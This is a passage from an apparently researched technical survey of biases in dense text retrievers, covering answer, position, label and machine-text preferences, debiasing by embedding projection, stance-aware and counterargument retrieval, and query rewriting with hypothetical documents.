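| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% |

The first column exceeds 50% for every retriever, but preferring a true statement to a false one is not clearly a fault. The second column may partly reflect how badly retrievers distinguish relations, regardless of the answer a passage contains. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the relation in the question. The trend within each retriever is more convincing. Every retriever chose the wrong relation more often in the half of the examples where its prediction was stronger. For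 Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the rate was 75% in that half and 55% in the other.

The team also used questions with several correct answers, so no answer had the advantage of being the only true one. All the retrievers they tested still tended to rank evidence for the answer they predicted above evidence for the other answers.

Much of this bias seems to originate before retrieval training. When Avigad and colleagues computed x from the original language model instead of the trained retriever, it predicted the retriever's preferences about as well. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.60, compared with 0.21 to 0.52 when x came from the retriever.

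Search-by-answer bias confirms what the model predicts, not what the user believes. The question about Roy contains no guess, and a user who was sure that he was Bulgarian would still tend to get passages about India. On a contested topic, the result would depend on the model's predictions:

- **Fixed preference:** If the model predicts "yes" for "Is nuclear energy good?" and "no" for "Is nuclear energy bad?", articles in favor of nuclear energy gain both times.
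- **Affirmation preference:** If the model predicts "yes" for both questions, articles that say yes gain each time.
- **Own-stance preference:** If the model predicts arguments against nuclear energy after "nuclear energy is bad" and arguments for it after "nuclear energy is good", articles that agree with the query gain.

The last case is plausible because language models learn to continue a text in a way that fits its beginning. But Avigad and colleagues tested only facts with one-word answers, so nobody knows which case applies to opinions.

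### Position bias follows the training examples

The pairs of queries and documents in a retriever's training data can also create a bias or reverse one. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, showed this for bias about where in a document the answer appears. They divided Wikipedia articles into thirds and had GPT-4o-mini write questions that only the beginning, middle or end could answer. They kept a question only if three rerankers all scored the intended third clearly above the others.

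The team trained eight language models of different designs on four sets of about 41,000 examples. The answers were all at the beginning of the text in one set, all in the middle in another and all at the end in a third. The fourth set had equal numbers of each. Everything else about the training was the same.

After training, all eight models favored the position where answers had appeared in their training examples. The metric nDCG@10 measures search quality from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant documents near the top of the list. When answers came early in a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on examples with early answers and 0.415 after training on examples with late answers. When answers came late, it scored 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. Before this training, some models slightly favored beginnings and others endings, so the examples could override an existing tendency.

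Balanced examples largely removed the bias. The team measured the drop in each model's score from its best position to its worst, as a share of the best score. On one benchmark, this drop was 57% to 87% smaller after balanced training than after the worst one-sided training, with little or no loss in average quality.

Yu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning a shortcut. The training loss rewards any feature that separates relevant documents from the rest, even one unrelated to meaning. If the answer is always in the first third of the document, a model can lower its loss by giving that part more weight.

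Benchmarks may hide such shortcuts. On three standard search datasets, models trained on beginnings had an average score of 0.393, compared with 0.345 for models with balanced training. The biased models did better because most of the evidence in two of the datasets is near the start of the documents. Similarly, if the documents labeled relevant in a benchmark mostly agreed with the queries, a preference for agreement would raise a retriever's score, and developers would have no reason to look for it.

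### Labels can teach a preference that ignores the query

Some documents are more likely than others to be labeled as the right answer in a training set. Valentini and colleagues found that retrievers favor self-contained overviews of mainstream topics, and they ran a small experiment to test whether labels could cause this kind of preference. They put a meaningless marker, the letter X in brackets, at the start of 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the unjudged ones.

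They then trained two small language models on this set and tested them on queries for which half of the relevant documents had the marker. The models were worse at finding the relevant documents that lacked it. BM25, which does not learn from labels, did not show this gap, and neither did models trained with the marker on half of each group. The marker had no meaning and no connection to any query, so the labels alone had created the preference.

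Real datasets contain less obvious markers. The queries in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, come from heavily visited Wikipedia articles, so its relevant documents tend to be about famous subjects. For MIRACL, people wrote questions after reading the first 100 words of an article, which favors introductions. Three leading retrievers seem to have learned similar preferences. The scores that indicate which documents each one favors have correlations of 0.49 to 0.69. Valentini and colleagues caution that their evidence for these retrievers is correlational, unlike the evidence from the marker experiment.

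If most documents labeled relevant to questions about nuclear energy supported it, a retriever could learn a fixed preference for that side. Switching to another retriever might not help, because many retrievers learn from the same datasets.

### The preference for machine-written text

Several studies have found that dense retrievers rank text written by language models above human text with the same meaning. Two teams asked whether this preference comes from MS MARCO, a large dataset that developers often use to train retrievers. It contains search queries and passages that people marked as relevant to them.

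In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) mixed human-written passages with versions that Llama 2 had rewritten. They scored how well a retriever found each kind and expressed the difference as a percentage of the average score. A positive number means a preference for human text. After training on MS MARCO, Contriever went from +19.9 to −25.5 on scientific abstracts and from +17.7 to −22.6 on Wikipedia passages.

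Results for the other models don't fully support the paper's conclusion that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings toward machine-written text. The team compared four models on two collections. Machine-written text had the advantage in four of the eight cases before training and in seven afterward. But in three cases the score moved toward human-written text, because a strong preference for machine-written text weakened or disappeared. Several of these models also became much worse at search, so Contriever is the clearest example.

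A different comparison better isolates the effect of the training data. Contriever scored +96.4 when Xion and Nejdl trained it on the human-written Wikipedia passages and −49.7 when they trained it on Llama 2's versions of the same passages.

In *Data, Not Model*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) explain how training could make a retriever favor machine-written text. In MS MARCO, passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and use slightly more specific words than the rest, and machine-written text differs from human text in the same ways. The team subtracted the average vector of irrelevant passages from that of relevant ones, and the average vector of human text from that of machine-written text. The two differences pointed in similar directions, so a retriever that learns to score relevant passages higher also learns to favor machine-written ones.

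To test this, the team changed only the negatives. Training usually combines other queries' relevant passages, which share the polished style, with hard negatives, which often lack it. The team measured bias as the share of human text in the top five results minus the share of machine-written text, giving higher ranks more weight. The average was −0.099 with both kinds of negatives and −0.109 with hard negatives alone, but only −0.024 with other queries' passages alone. That last setup also made search slightly worse, with nDCG@5 falling from 0.493 to 0.475.

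Fluency may not be the feature that matters. When Xion and Nejdl measured how predictable each passage was to the retriever itself, the more predictable version got the higher score only about half the time. But both studies support the broader conclusion that the preference depends on the training data.

### Subtracting a bias from the embeddings

If a bias corresponds to a direction in embedding space, engineers can try to remove it without retraining the model. Huang and colleagues averaged the difference between the vectors of machine-written and human passages over 1,000 pairs and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction n. They then changed each passage's vector v to

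v′ = v − (v·n) n

The dot product v·n measures how far the vector extends in the biased direction, and the formula removes that part. Removing it barely changed search quality. Across five datasets, the average bias fell to 59% of its original size for the retriever RetroMAE and to 90% for DRAGON.

ANCE's average bias rose from 0.093 to 0.121 when direction is ignored. With direction included, its average fell to 28%, the largest apparent improvement, because its score on one dataset went from −0.042 to +0.168. That is a larger bias in the opposite direction, and it canceled out negative scores on other datasets.

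The same method could in principle remove stance. Suppose topic and stance are perpendicular, as in the earlier example, and let c be the cosine between the true stance direction s and the estimated direction n. Removing the component along n from the document vectors leaves a share 1 − c² of the own-stance effect. A perfect estimate removes the whole effect, but with a cosine of 0.6, 64% remains. Engineers would probably also need a separate estimate for each debate, since the direction of stance differs by topic. A retriever without stance information could not find arguments for one side when a user asked for them. Tang and colleagues add that someone could use such directions to strengthen a bias instead of removing it.

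### How much agreement the labels would have to contain

Preferences for certain positions, overviews and machine-written text favor the same documents whichever side the query takes. To create a preference for documents that share the query's stance, training must teach the model that the right document depends on that stance. The rest of this argument is an inference from the training loss, not an experimental result.

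Consider two documents, one for nuclear energy and one against it, that are otherwise alike and appear equally often in the training data. Suppose that when the query takes a side, its positive is the agreeing document in a share p of cases and the opposing document in the rest. Van den Oord and colleagues' result about the best possible score then implies that, after ideal training, the agreeing document leads by

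lead = τ × ln(p / (1 − p))

where τ is the temperature in the loss. If p is 50%, the lead is zero. In the earlier worked example, the agreeing document led by 0.01. With τ at 0.05, a p of only 55% would produce that lead. In the invented collection of 1,000 articles, the same lead filled about 64% of the top ten with agreeing documents. A slight imbalance in the labels could therefore become a larger one in the results.

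Such an imbalance could arise even without human labels. Contriever learns by treating nearby passages from the same document as a matching pair, and two passages from an opinion article usually take the same side. Chen and Choi found an own-stance preference in Contriever, but they also found one in BM25, so the result is weak evidence that Contriever's training caused the preference.

Real training may fall well short of the ideal. If the other documents in a batch are about unrelated topics such as recipes and football, the model can bring its loss close to zero by matching topic alone, and learning stance would barely reduce it further. This may be why ordinary encoders separate opposing arguments poorly.

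### Contradictions and counterarguments

When hard negatives contradict the query, topic no longer distinguishes the right document from the wrong one. *SimCSE* (2021), a method for training sentence embeddings, takes such negatives from datasets in which people read a sentence and wrote one that must be true and one that must be false if the original is true. It uses the true sentence as the positive and the false one as the hard negative. Adding these negatives raised performance from 84.9 to 86.2. *Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings from Scratch* (2023) has a language model write the negatives, prompting it for sentences with an opposing meaning but a similar context and structure.

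Suppose engineers did the same with opinions, using queries from both sides. For "nuclear energy is good", training would increase q₊·(d₊ − d₋), the lead of the favorable document. For "nuclear energy is bad", it would increase q₋·(d₋ − d₊), the lead of the unfavorable one. The sum of these two leads is

q₊·(d₊ − d₋) + q₋·(d₋ − d₊) = (q₊ − q₋)·(d₊ − d₋)

which is the own-stance effect. Training that teaches an encoder to tell the two sides apart in this way should also make it favor agreement more strongly. A better score on tests of negation or contradiction could thus come with more one-sided results for people who type an opinion.

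Training on counterarguments should instead make the retriever favor documents that disagree with the query. If the positive for each query is a document that disputes it and the hard negative is one that agrees, the loss falls as the disputing document's score rises relative to the agreeing one's. Training therefore pushes the own-stance effect down, eventually below zero.

The closest evidence fits this prediction. After Ghafouri and colleagues trained their encoder on stance, the gap in lean between the results for their two abortion slogans grew from 0.87 to 1.43, although the trained encoder returned few tweets. Sparacino and colleagues trained Qwen3-Embedding-8B with wrong-stance documents as hard negatives, which reduced its share of wrong-side results from 39.7% to 2%. But their queries asked for supporting or attacking arguments, so the model learned to follow that request rather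 than to agree by default.

Training an encoder on sentences that directly contradict each other may have less effect than training it on opposing arguments, and may do little to help it separate arguments that conflict only in their implications. The encoder that Ghafouri and colleagues started from could already separate contradictory sentences but not the two sides of a debate.

### An experiment to test this

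Researchers could settle much of this by adapting the design of Yu and colleagues. They would collect matched documents for and against many claims, with queries from both sides, and create five versions of the training data. The relevant document would agree with the query in 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the examples, depending on the version. They would train the same language models on each version twice, once with ordinary negatives and once with the opposing document as a hard negative. Yu and colleagues completed 32 such training runs on models with at most 1.1 billion parameters, so the computing required should be manageable.

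Researchers would test each model before and after training, using new topics and reversing every query. If labels are the main cause, the own-stance effect should rise with the share of agreeing examples and be close to zero at 50%. If it stayed positive when every training example disagreed with its query, the cause would more likely be the original language model or the wording. Researchers could then measure how much of the effect comes from wording by using a second set of test documents, with each side's arguments rewritten in the other side's vocabulary.

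## Training retrievers to find a requested side

Some searchers specify which side they want, such as a debater looking for arguments against nuclear energy or a fact-checker looking for evidence that contradicts a claim. In stance-aware retrieval, the system is given a claim and an instruction to find support or opposition, and it has to return documents that match both the topic and the requested side. Ordinary retrievers do this poorly because topic dominates their similarity scores. Training makes them much better at matching the requested side, but they then make more mistakes about the topic.

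### A benchmark for perspectives

In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned six existing datasets into a test of whether retrievers respond to small changes in what a query asks for. Each query has a root, which gives the subject, and a perspective, which narrows what counts as a match.

| Task | Root query | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | A claim | Supports or opposes it |
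| Fact-checking | A factual statement | Supports or refutes it |
| Political news | A topic | From left-wing, center or right-wing media |
| World news | A news story | Same topic, but in a particular country |
| Question answering | An ambiguous question | A detail that settles it, such as a US state |
| Stories | A sentence | Similar to it or analogous to it |

A retriever succeeds on a query if the right document is among its top five results. The version of SimCSE trained on contradictions did best, averaging 44.3% across the six tasks. A version trained without them scored 41.8%, so learning from contradictions seems to have helped only a little. BM25 scored 35.8% and DPR 33.2%. Contriever and TART scored below 8%, but they also failed at tasks unrelated to stance, such as finding the marriage age in a given state, so a technical problem may explain their low scores.

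These scores do not measure sensitivity to stance alone. A retriever that ignored the perspective would still score perfectly if it put both sides' documents in its top five. Some of the failures must therefore be failures to find documents on the topic.

Zhao and colleagues also searched with the root queries alone. The argument collection had equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents, but 55% to 66% of the relevant documents the retrievers found were supporting. The researchers call these queries neutral, but each one contains a claim, such as that schools should allow military recruitment. Because the team did not reverse the claims, the result could reflect either a preference for documents that agree with the query or a general preference for the supporting arguments, regardless of the query's stance.

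### Removing the perspective from the query

Zhao and colleagues tried to improve SimCSE without retraining it. Their method, perspective-aware projection, has four steps:

1. Encode the full query as a vector q, and encode the perspective phrase (such as "opposes") separately as p.
2. Subtract the part of q that points in the direction of p: qₚ = q − (q·p / ‖p‖²) p.
3. Optionally, do the same to every document vector.
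4. Rank the documents by their cosine similarity to qₚ.

The researchers describe this as emphasizing the perspective, but the formula removes it. Huang and colleagues used the same operation to remove the direction of machine-written text from document vectors. For a document vector c, the new dot product is

qₚ·c = q·c − (q·p)(p·c) / ‖p‖²

If q and p point in similar directions, a document's score drops more the more it resembles the perspective phrase. This reduces how much an article's score benefits from merely talking about opposing things. Any remaining sensitivity to the requested side must come from how the encoder encoded the phrase and the claim together.

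The average score rose from 44.3% to 46.0%, or to 46.4% when the team also changed the document vectors. Encoding the root query and the perspective separately, then adding their vectors, gave 45.8%. Adding the perspective helped about as much as removing it, so the small gain is weak evidence of why either method works.

The team reports larger benefits when a language model used the results to write essays for or against 30 claims. The correlation between an essay's tone and the requested side was −0.02 with ordinary SimCSE, 0.21 with projection and 0.16 with no retrieval. The paper marks the last two as statistically significant, but with one essay per claim, a correlation would have to reach about 0.36 to be significant. Tone is also an unreliable guide to stance.

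### Instructions that name a side

Sparacino and colleagues test this more directly. They put an instruction such as "Find statements rejecting" before a claim and classify the results by whether they match the claim, the requested side, both or neither.

They check as many results as there are right answers. If a claim has four attacking arguments, they look at the top four results for the attack query, so a perfect retriever would score 100%. They tested three encoders that accept instructions (BGE-Large, Instructor-XL and Qwen3-Embedding-8B) and then fine-tuned each one. The table shows results for 71 claims held out of training, with instructions the models had not been trained on.

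| Encoder | Right argument: before → after | Wrong side: before → after | Wrong claim: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 41.9% → 82.2% | 38.1% → 8.8% | 19.9% → 9.0% |
| Instructor-XL | 53.1% → 83.9% | 45.9% → 9.4% | 1.0% → 6.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 59.7% → 95.0% | 39.7% → 2.0% | 0.7% → 3.0% |

A retriever that always found the right claim but ignored the instruction would return the wrong side 50% of the time on average. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 did somewhat better than that and Instructor-XL only slightly better. BGE-Large's wrong-side rate of 38.1% is lower than Qwen3's 39.7% only because so many of BGE-Large's results were about other claims.

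### Errors on support and attack instructions

Every query includes the claim. If an encoder favors documents that agree with the query, it should make more mistakes when the instruction asks for attacks on the claim than when it asks for support. Sparacino and colleagues report results for the two kinds of instruction separately, so this can be checked. The table shows how often each encoder returned the wrong side on the held-out claims and on a separate set of 750 claims.

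| Encoder | Held-out claims: support / attack | 750 claims: support / attack |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 42.0% / 34.2% | 29.6% / 41.6% |
| Instructor-XL | 41.0% / 50.7% | 40.8% / 41.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 36.3% / 43.0% | 28.5% / 38.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, fine-tuned | 1.8% / 2.3% | 4.0% / 3.8% |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 made more errors on attack instructions in five of the six test sets. When instructed to find attacks on the held-out claims, Instructor-XL returned more supporting arguments (50.7%) than attacking ones (48.2%). Both results fit a preference for text that agrees with the query, which works against an instruction to find attacks.

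BGE-Large is an exception on the held-out claims. It returned many attacking arguments about other claims, both when instructed to find attacks (18.1% of results) and when instructed to find support (13.6%). This looks like a fixed preference for attacking arguments in that collection. The team did not reverse the claims, so the other encoders' higher error rates for attacks could also have another cause, such as supporting arguments repeating more of the claim's words.

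### What fine-tuning changed

The team trained the encoders on 31,800 triplets, each with a query, an argument on the requested side of a claim and an argument on the wrong side of the same claim. The loss function was a variant of InfoNCE, so arguments about other claims in the same batch also served as negatives. Each batch had only eight triplets per processor, so training mainly pushed the encoders to separate the two sides.

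To find out what the encoders learned, Sparacino and colleagues removed each word w from the query in turn and measured the change in similarity to a document:

Δ(w) = similarity without w − similarity with w

One measure based on these changes is relative instruction sensitivity, the share of the total change due to the instruction rather than the claim. It ignores whether each change is positive or negative. For Qwen3, this share rose from 25% to 36% after fine-tuning.

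Directional impact is the average of Δ for stance words such as "supporting" and "attacking". It should be positive for arguments on the wrong side, because deleting "attacking" from the query should bring supporting arguments closer. It should be negative for arguments on the requested side. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3's values were 0.035 for the wrong side and −0.008 for the requested side. Afterward, they were 0.238 and −0.199. Fine-tuning therefore increased the advantage that the stance word gave the requested side from about 0.04 to about 0.44.

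The researchers acknowledge that some of the change in similarity may have nothing to do with stance, because deleting a word can leave a query ungrammatical. But the increase is large, and it matches the fall in wrong-side results.

### Topical collapse

Fine-tuning also made the encoders more likely to return arguments that took the requested side but on a different claim. A query for arguments against nuclear energy might return an argument against wind farms. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse. On 150 claims with arguments written by GPT-5, such arguments rose from 5.6% to 12.9% of Qwen3's results.

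The team suspected that the training data was the cause, because every triplet contrasted two arguments about the same claim. The researchers tried two changes:

- **Mixed negatives:** A third of the triplets had a negative on the wrong side of the same claim, a third had one on the requested side of another claim, and a third had one that was wrong on both counts. The total number of triplets stayed the same.
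- **Stance-inverted arguments:** Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote arguments to take the other side in nearly the same words, and these rewrites replaced half of the wrong-side negatives.

The rewrites were meant to stop the encoder from relying on accidental differences in vocabulary. Opposing arguments in the original data had an average word overlap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the rewritten pairs.

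Simply negating an argument could turn a true statement into a false one, and the encoder might learn to detect falsehoods instead of stance. Gemini therefore had to write counterarguments that accepted the facts but denied that they supported the conclusion. For example, "Reactors emit little carbon, so nuclear energy is good" might become "Reactors emit little carbon, but that does not make nuclear energy good."

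The table shows Qwen3's results on four test sets. In each cell, the first number is the share of results that address the right claim but take the wrong side. The second is the share that take the requested side but address the wrong claim.

| Training | GPT-5 arguments (150 claims) | Evaluation set (750 claims) | Fact-checking (1,746 claims) | Brain tumor treatment (14 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
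| No fine-tuning | 28.9% / 5.6% | 33.5% / 2.3% | 33.0% / 9.3% | 19.3% / 12.3% |
| Wrong-side negatives only | 1.5% / 12.9% | 3.9% / 11.7% | 3.0% / 29.2% | 3.7% / 32.4% |
| Mixed negatives | 1.8% / 11.8% | 4.9% / 9.8% | 3.6% / 28.3% | 3.7% / 27.8% |
| Mixed negatives and inverted arguments | 2.7% / 11.0% | 6.2% / 7.8% | 4.2% / 26.2% | 3.3% / 27.8% |

Training with only wrong-side negatives still raised the share of right arguments on the GPT-5 set from 62.8% to 84.9%, so "collapse" is a strong word for that set, though it suits the other collections better. On the fact-checking set, nearly three in ten results were about another claim. On the tumor set, the share of right arguments fell from 66.6% to 63.9% because the loss of on-topic results outweighed the improvement in stance, but 14 claims are too few to rely on.

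Some of these topic errors may be harmless. The team counted every argument written about another claim as off topic, even if the two claims were closely related. An argument against one claim about vaccines might also be a good argument against another. Such overlap is likely to be more common in collections with more claims, which could explain part of the high figure for fact-checking.

The changes to the training data helped less than the paper's conclusion suggests. On the GPT-5 set, the off-topic share fell only from 12.9% to 11.0%, still about twice what it was before any fine-tuning. On the set of 750 claims, it fell from 11.7% to 7.8%, but wrong-side results rose from 3.9% to 6.2%, offsetting more than half of that improvement. The share of right arguments rose by two percentage points.

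The other two encoders did worse on stance. With both changes, BGE-Large's wrong-side share on the 750 claims rose from 12.4% to 23.2%, while its off-topic share fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. Instructor-XL's wrong-side share rose from 17.5% to 31.4%. The researchers suggest that these models lack the capacity to represent both topic and stance well, but the three encoders also differ in design, so size may not be the reason.

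### Adding word matching

Adding BM25 scores can help a retriever that drifts off topic. Sparacino and colleagues combined the scores of their best Qwen3 model with BM25's, giving BM25 a weight of 0.1. The share of right arguments rose from 69.0% to 72.3% on the tumor set and from 67.0% to 69.7% on the fact-checking set. But the share of wrong-side arguments on the fact-checking set also rose, from 4.2% to 5.8%, and reached 8.5% when they doubled BM25's weight.

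They describe BM25 as stance-blind, and it is blind to instructions that request a stance. It matches "rejecting" like any other word in the query, and an argument against a claim rarely contains that word. But BM25 can score opposing texts differently when their wording differs. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and Yates (2026) edited documents that supported a fact so that they supported its negation, which produced about 63,000 pairs of near-identical texts. BM25 distinguished the originals from the edited versions much better than did dense retrievers from the Qwen3 and Jina families, which stayed close to chance.

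*Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical search system that uses this strength to find contradictions without training a retriever. The system runs separate searches for research that supports a statement and research that contradicts it. To find support, BM25 selects 100 abstracts and a cross-encoder reranks them. To find contradictions, BM25 selects 1,000 abstracts, a filter keeps sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of", and a language model classifies each sentence by whether it contradicts the statement.

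Sahoo and colleagues scored the search for contradictions by averaging 1/r, where r is the rank of the first correct result. Their dense retrieval method scored 0.023, and the BM25 system scored 0.750. Much of the BM25 system's score came from the filter and the language model, so the gap doesn't show how BM25 alone compares with embeddings. The filter misses contradictions that contain no negation, such as a trial's finding that a drug is harmful when the statement calls it safe.

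### Why a reranker did not help

Cross-encoders handled negation much better than dense retrievers in the NevIR test, so a reranker might correct an encoder's stance errors. Sparacino and colleagues tested this using Qwen3-Reranker-8B without extra training. The table shows the share of results on the wrong side for the held-out claims.

| System | Support instructions | Attack instructions | Average |
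|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 36.3% | 43.0% | 39.7% |
| Original encoder and reranker | 30.5% | 46.5% | 38.5% |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuned encoder and reranker | 30.0% | 40.6% | 35.3% |

The reranker barely changed the original encoder's average because it reduced errors on support instructions but increased them on attack instructions. In both cases, it moved arguments that agreed with the claim upward. It also undid most of the benefit of fine-tuning, cutting the share of right arguments from 95.0% to 64.5%.

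The researchers attribute the result to word matching that the reranker learned in earlier training, but they did not test this explanation. Another possibility is that the reranker learned to judge relevance, and arguments on both sides of a claim are relevant to it. In NevIR, by contrast, only one of the two documents answers the query. The experiment covers a single reranker, which was not trained on the triplets used to fine-tune the encoder and might do much better if it were. Until someone tests that, developers who fine-tune an encoder for stance should check that a later stage does not reverse the result.

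### Finding the best counterargument

In another line of research, the query is an argument with no instruction, and the system has to find the best reply. Wachsmuth, Syed and Stein (2018), in *Retrieval of the Best Counterargument without Prior Topic Knowledge*, proposed that the best counterargument addresses the same aspects of a topic and takes the opposite stance. They tested this on arguments from idebate.org, a debating website. Their collection, which became the ArguAna benchmark, pairs 6,753 arguments with counterarguments from 1,069 debates.

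In one pair, the argument against a ban on smoking in enclosed public places is that it would be hard to enforce. The counterargument is that about 99% of premises in Scotland were following such a ban three months after it began. An article about the dangers of secondhand smoke would also support the ban, but it would not answer the objection about enforcement.

Wachsmuth and colleagues scored candidates by combining measures of similarity and dissimilarity. When the system only had to choose among opposing arguments from the right debate, about eight on average, it ranked the best one first 60% of the time. When it had to search the whole test set, it did so about a third of the time.

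Shi, Cao and Nguyen (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Similarity and Dissimilarity in Best Counter Argument Retrieval*, improved on this with the Bipolar-encoder. The model turns the argument and each candidate into vectors u and v, and first uses their dot product to pick a shortlist of similar arguments. A classifier then takes u, v and their entry-by-entry absolute difference, |u − v|, and estimates the probability that the candidate is the right reply.

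A dot product combines all the entries into one number, so it cannot show where two arguments differ. The difference vector keeps this information, and computing it from stored document vectors is faster than running a cross-encoder on every pair.

With a shortlist of ten, the Bipolar-encoder ranked the right counterargument first 48.9% of the time, compared with 30.0% for similarity alone using the same kind of encoder. Without the difference vector, accuracy fell to 13.4%, so the classifier produced a worse ranking than the shortlist's original order.

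Shi and colleagues also trained cross-encoders for this task, but the best one was right only 15.6% of the time. Using a cross-encoder to rerank the top ten results of an ordinary bi-encoder lowered accuracy from 14.9% to 6.2%, and reranking the top 50 lowered it to 1.8%. The training may have been at fault, because a model that could recognize a good reply should not get so much worse with a longer shortlist. Still, these results show that fine-tuning a cross-encoder does not guarantee success.

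### Measuring where two texts differ

*SPARSECL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also uses the pattern of differences between vectors, but reduces it to a single score. Suppose each entry in a vector represented one element of meaning. Two texts that contradict each other would then differ greatly in a few entries and hardly at all in the rest, because they discuss the same things and disagree on one point, while unrelated texts would differ a little in every entry. Ordinary encoders do not organize their vectors this way, so *SPARSECL* trains one that does.

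The score is a measure of sparsity named after Hoyer. For vectors h₁ and h₂ with d entries,

Hoyer(h₁, h₂) = (√d − ‖h₁ − h₂‖₁ / ‖h₁ − h₂‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where ‖h₁ − h₂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences and ‖h₁ − h₂‖₂ is the ordinary distance between the vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors differ in only one entry and 0 if they differ equally in all of them.

For vectors with four entries, a document that differs from the query by (1, 0, 0, 0) has a sum and a distance of 1, so its score is (2 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 1. A document that differs by (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) also has a distance of 1, but its sum is 2, so its score is (2 − 2) / (2 − 1) = 0. If all the vectors have length 1, both documents have the same cosine similarity to the query.

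Cosine similarity also causes a problem when searching for contradictions. Two paraphrases of a sentence both contradict its negation. If training pulls each paraphrase close to the negation, the paraphrases also end up close to each other, and a search for contradictions will return paraphrases too. The Hoyer score avoids this problem because two vectors can each have a sparse difference from a third without having a sparse difference from each other.

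Xu and colleagues train the encoder with an InfoNCE-style loss that uses the Hoyer score in place of cosine similarity. They use contradictions as positives and texts that agree with the query as hard negatives. Before training, the median score was about 0.21 for contradictions, paraphrases and random pairs. After training on one dataset, it was 0.63 for contradictions, 0.28 for paraphrases and 0.21 for random pairs.

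Sparsity alone does not ensure that two texts share a topic, so the final score adds it to the cosine similarity from an ordinary encoder:

F = cosine similarity + α × Hoyer score

The team chooses the weight α separately for each dataset. The system retrieves the top 1,000 documents by cosine similarity and reranks them with F.

The table shows search quality (nDCG@10) with the encoder bge-base-en-v1.5. For the MS MARCO and HotpotQA collections, GPT-4 wrote paraphrases and contradictions of existing passages.

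| Score | ArguAna | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.658 | 0.600 | 0.595 |
| Cosine similarity and Hoyer score | 0.704 | 0.909 | 0.967 |

The largest gains come from the artificial contradictions, which may be unusually easy to recognize. GPT-4 wrote both the training and the test examples, so the encoder could have learned how GPT-4 writes contradictions. One supposed contradiction of a passage about ice hockey describes a game in which players kick a leather ball on grass.

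### Why similarity does well on ArguAna

Cosine similarity can score 0.658 at finding counterarguments even if retrievers favor agreement, because a good counterargument discusses the same details as the argument it answers. In ArguAna, the counterargument is often the most similar text in the collection, and closer to the query than arguments on the query's own side that make a different point. Topic also outweighed stance in the earlier worked example.

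Xu and colleagues then made the test harder by adding paraphrases of the arguments. With one version of each argument in the collection, an encoder fine-tuned to find counterarguments by cosine similarity scored 0.471. The score fell to 0.303 with two versions and 0.228 with three. Adding the Hoyer score kept the result between 0.615 and 0.619 in all three cases.

Similarity search can therefore find opposing documents as long as few documents repeat the query's own point. On a popular claim, the web may contain hundreds of pages that make the same argument in slightly different words, which could push a good rebuttal out of the top ten results. ArguAna's original collection is an unrealistically easy test in this respect, while a collection with exact paraphrases of every argument is an extremely hard one.

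### What these methods do for other searchers

Fine-tuning a retriever to follow instructions helps only people who ask for the other side, and few people do. Most of the search terms that Leung and Urminsky collected were neutral.

Sparacino and colleagues included an instruction in every query, so it is unclear what their fine-tuned encoder returns for a bare claim such as "nuclear energy is good". Their training data contained similar numbers of supporting and attacking arguments, so it would not obviously teach the encoder to treat a bare claim as a request for support. But learning to separate the two sides could strengthen a preference for arguments that agree with the query, as it seemed to in the encoder of Ghafouri and colleagues. Repeating Sparacino and colleagues' test without the instructions would show whether this happens in their encoder.

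Ordinary retrievers can often find documents on a particular side when given a separate query for it. *MULTI3IR* tested three encoders for text and images on open-ended queries and found that the top 20 results mostly covered one dominant perspective. Searching for each perspective separately and merging the lists retrieved the missing documents, which fits Chen and Choi's results from reversing queries. If a separate query is enough to find the missing side, a system can get much of the benefit by running one, and a fine-tuned encoder would make that second search more accurate.

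A counterargument retriever does not need an instruction, because it always retrieves documents that disagree with the query. If it replaced ordinary search, everyone would get a list that was one-sided against their query. It makes more sense to use it to add a few strong counterarguments to the usual results.

The same methods can also make results more one-sided. When a query asked for arguments supporting a held-out claim, 36.3% of the results from the original Qwen3 encoder attacked the claim, compared with 1.8% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned system follows the request more faithfully, but the searcher rarely comes across opposing arguments by accident.

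Xu and colleagues also use their method to delete contradictions. They added false passages to a collection, gave the system a trusted version of each original, and had it remove the three passages that most strongly contradicted each trusted version. On HotpotQA, the share of false passages that appeared in the top ten results fell from 44% to 2%. The method detects that two texts disagree but not which one is right, so it could also remove accurate counter-evidence if someone supplied a one-sided set of trusted documents.

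## Rewriting queries and balancing the results

Developers who can't retrain a retriever can still change the query before the search or reorder the results afterward. Either change can add a slant as well as remove one.

### Searching with a made-up document

A short question and a long article can have quite different vectors even when the article answers the question. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, address this with hypothetical document embeddings, or HyDE:

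1. A language model writes one or more passages that could answer the query.
2. An encoder turns each passage into a vector.
3. The system averages these vectors.
4. It returns the real documents whose vectors are closest to the average.

*Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) explains that the retriever then compares documents with documents, so it doesn't need labeled examples of which documents suit which queries. The made-up passages may contain false details, but Gao and colleagues rely on the encoder to filter these out, since one vector cannot hold everything in a passage.

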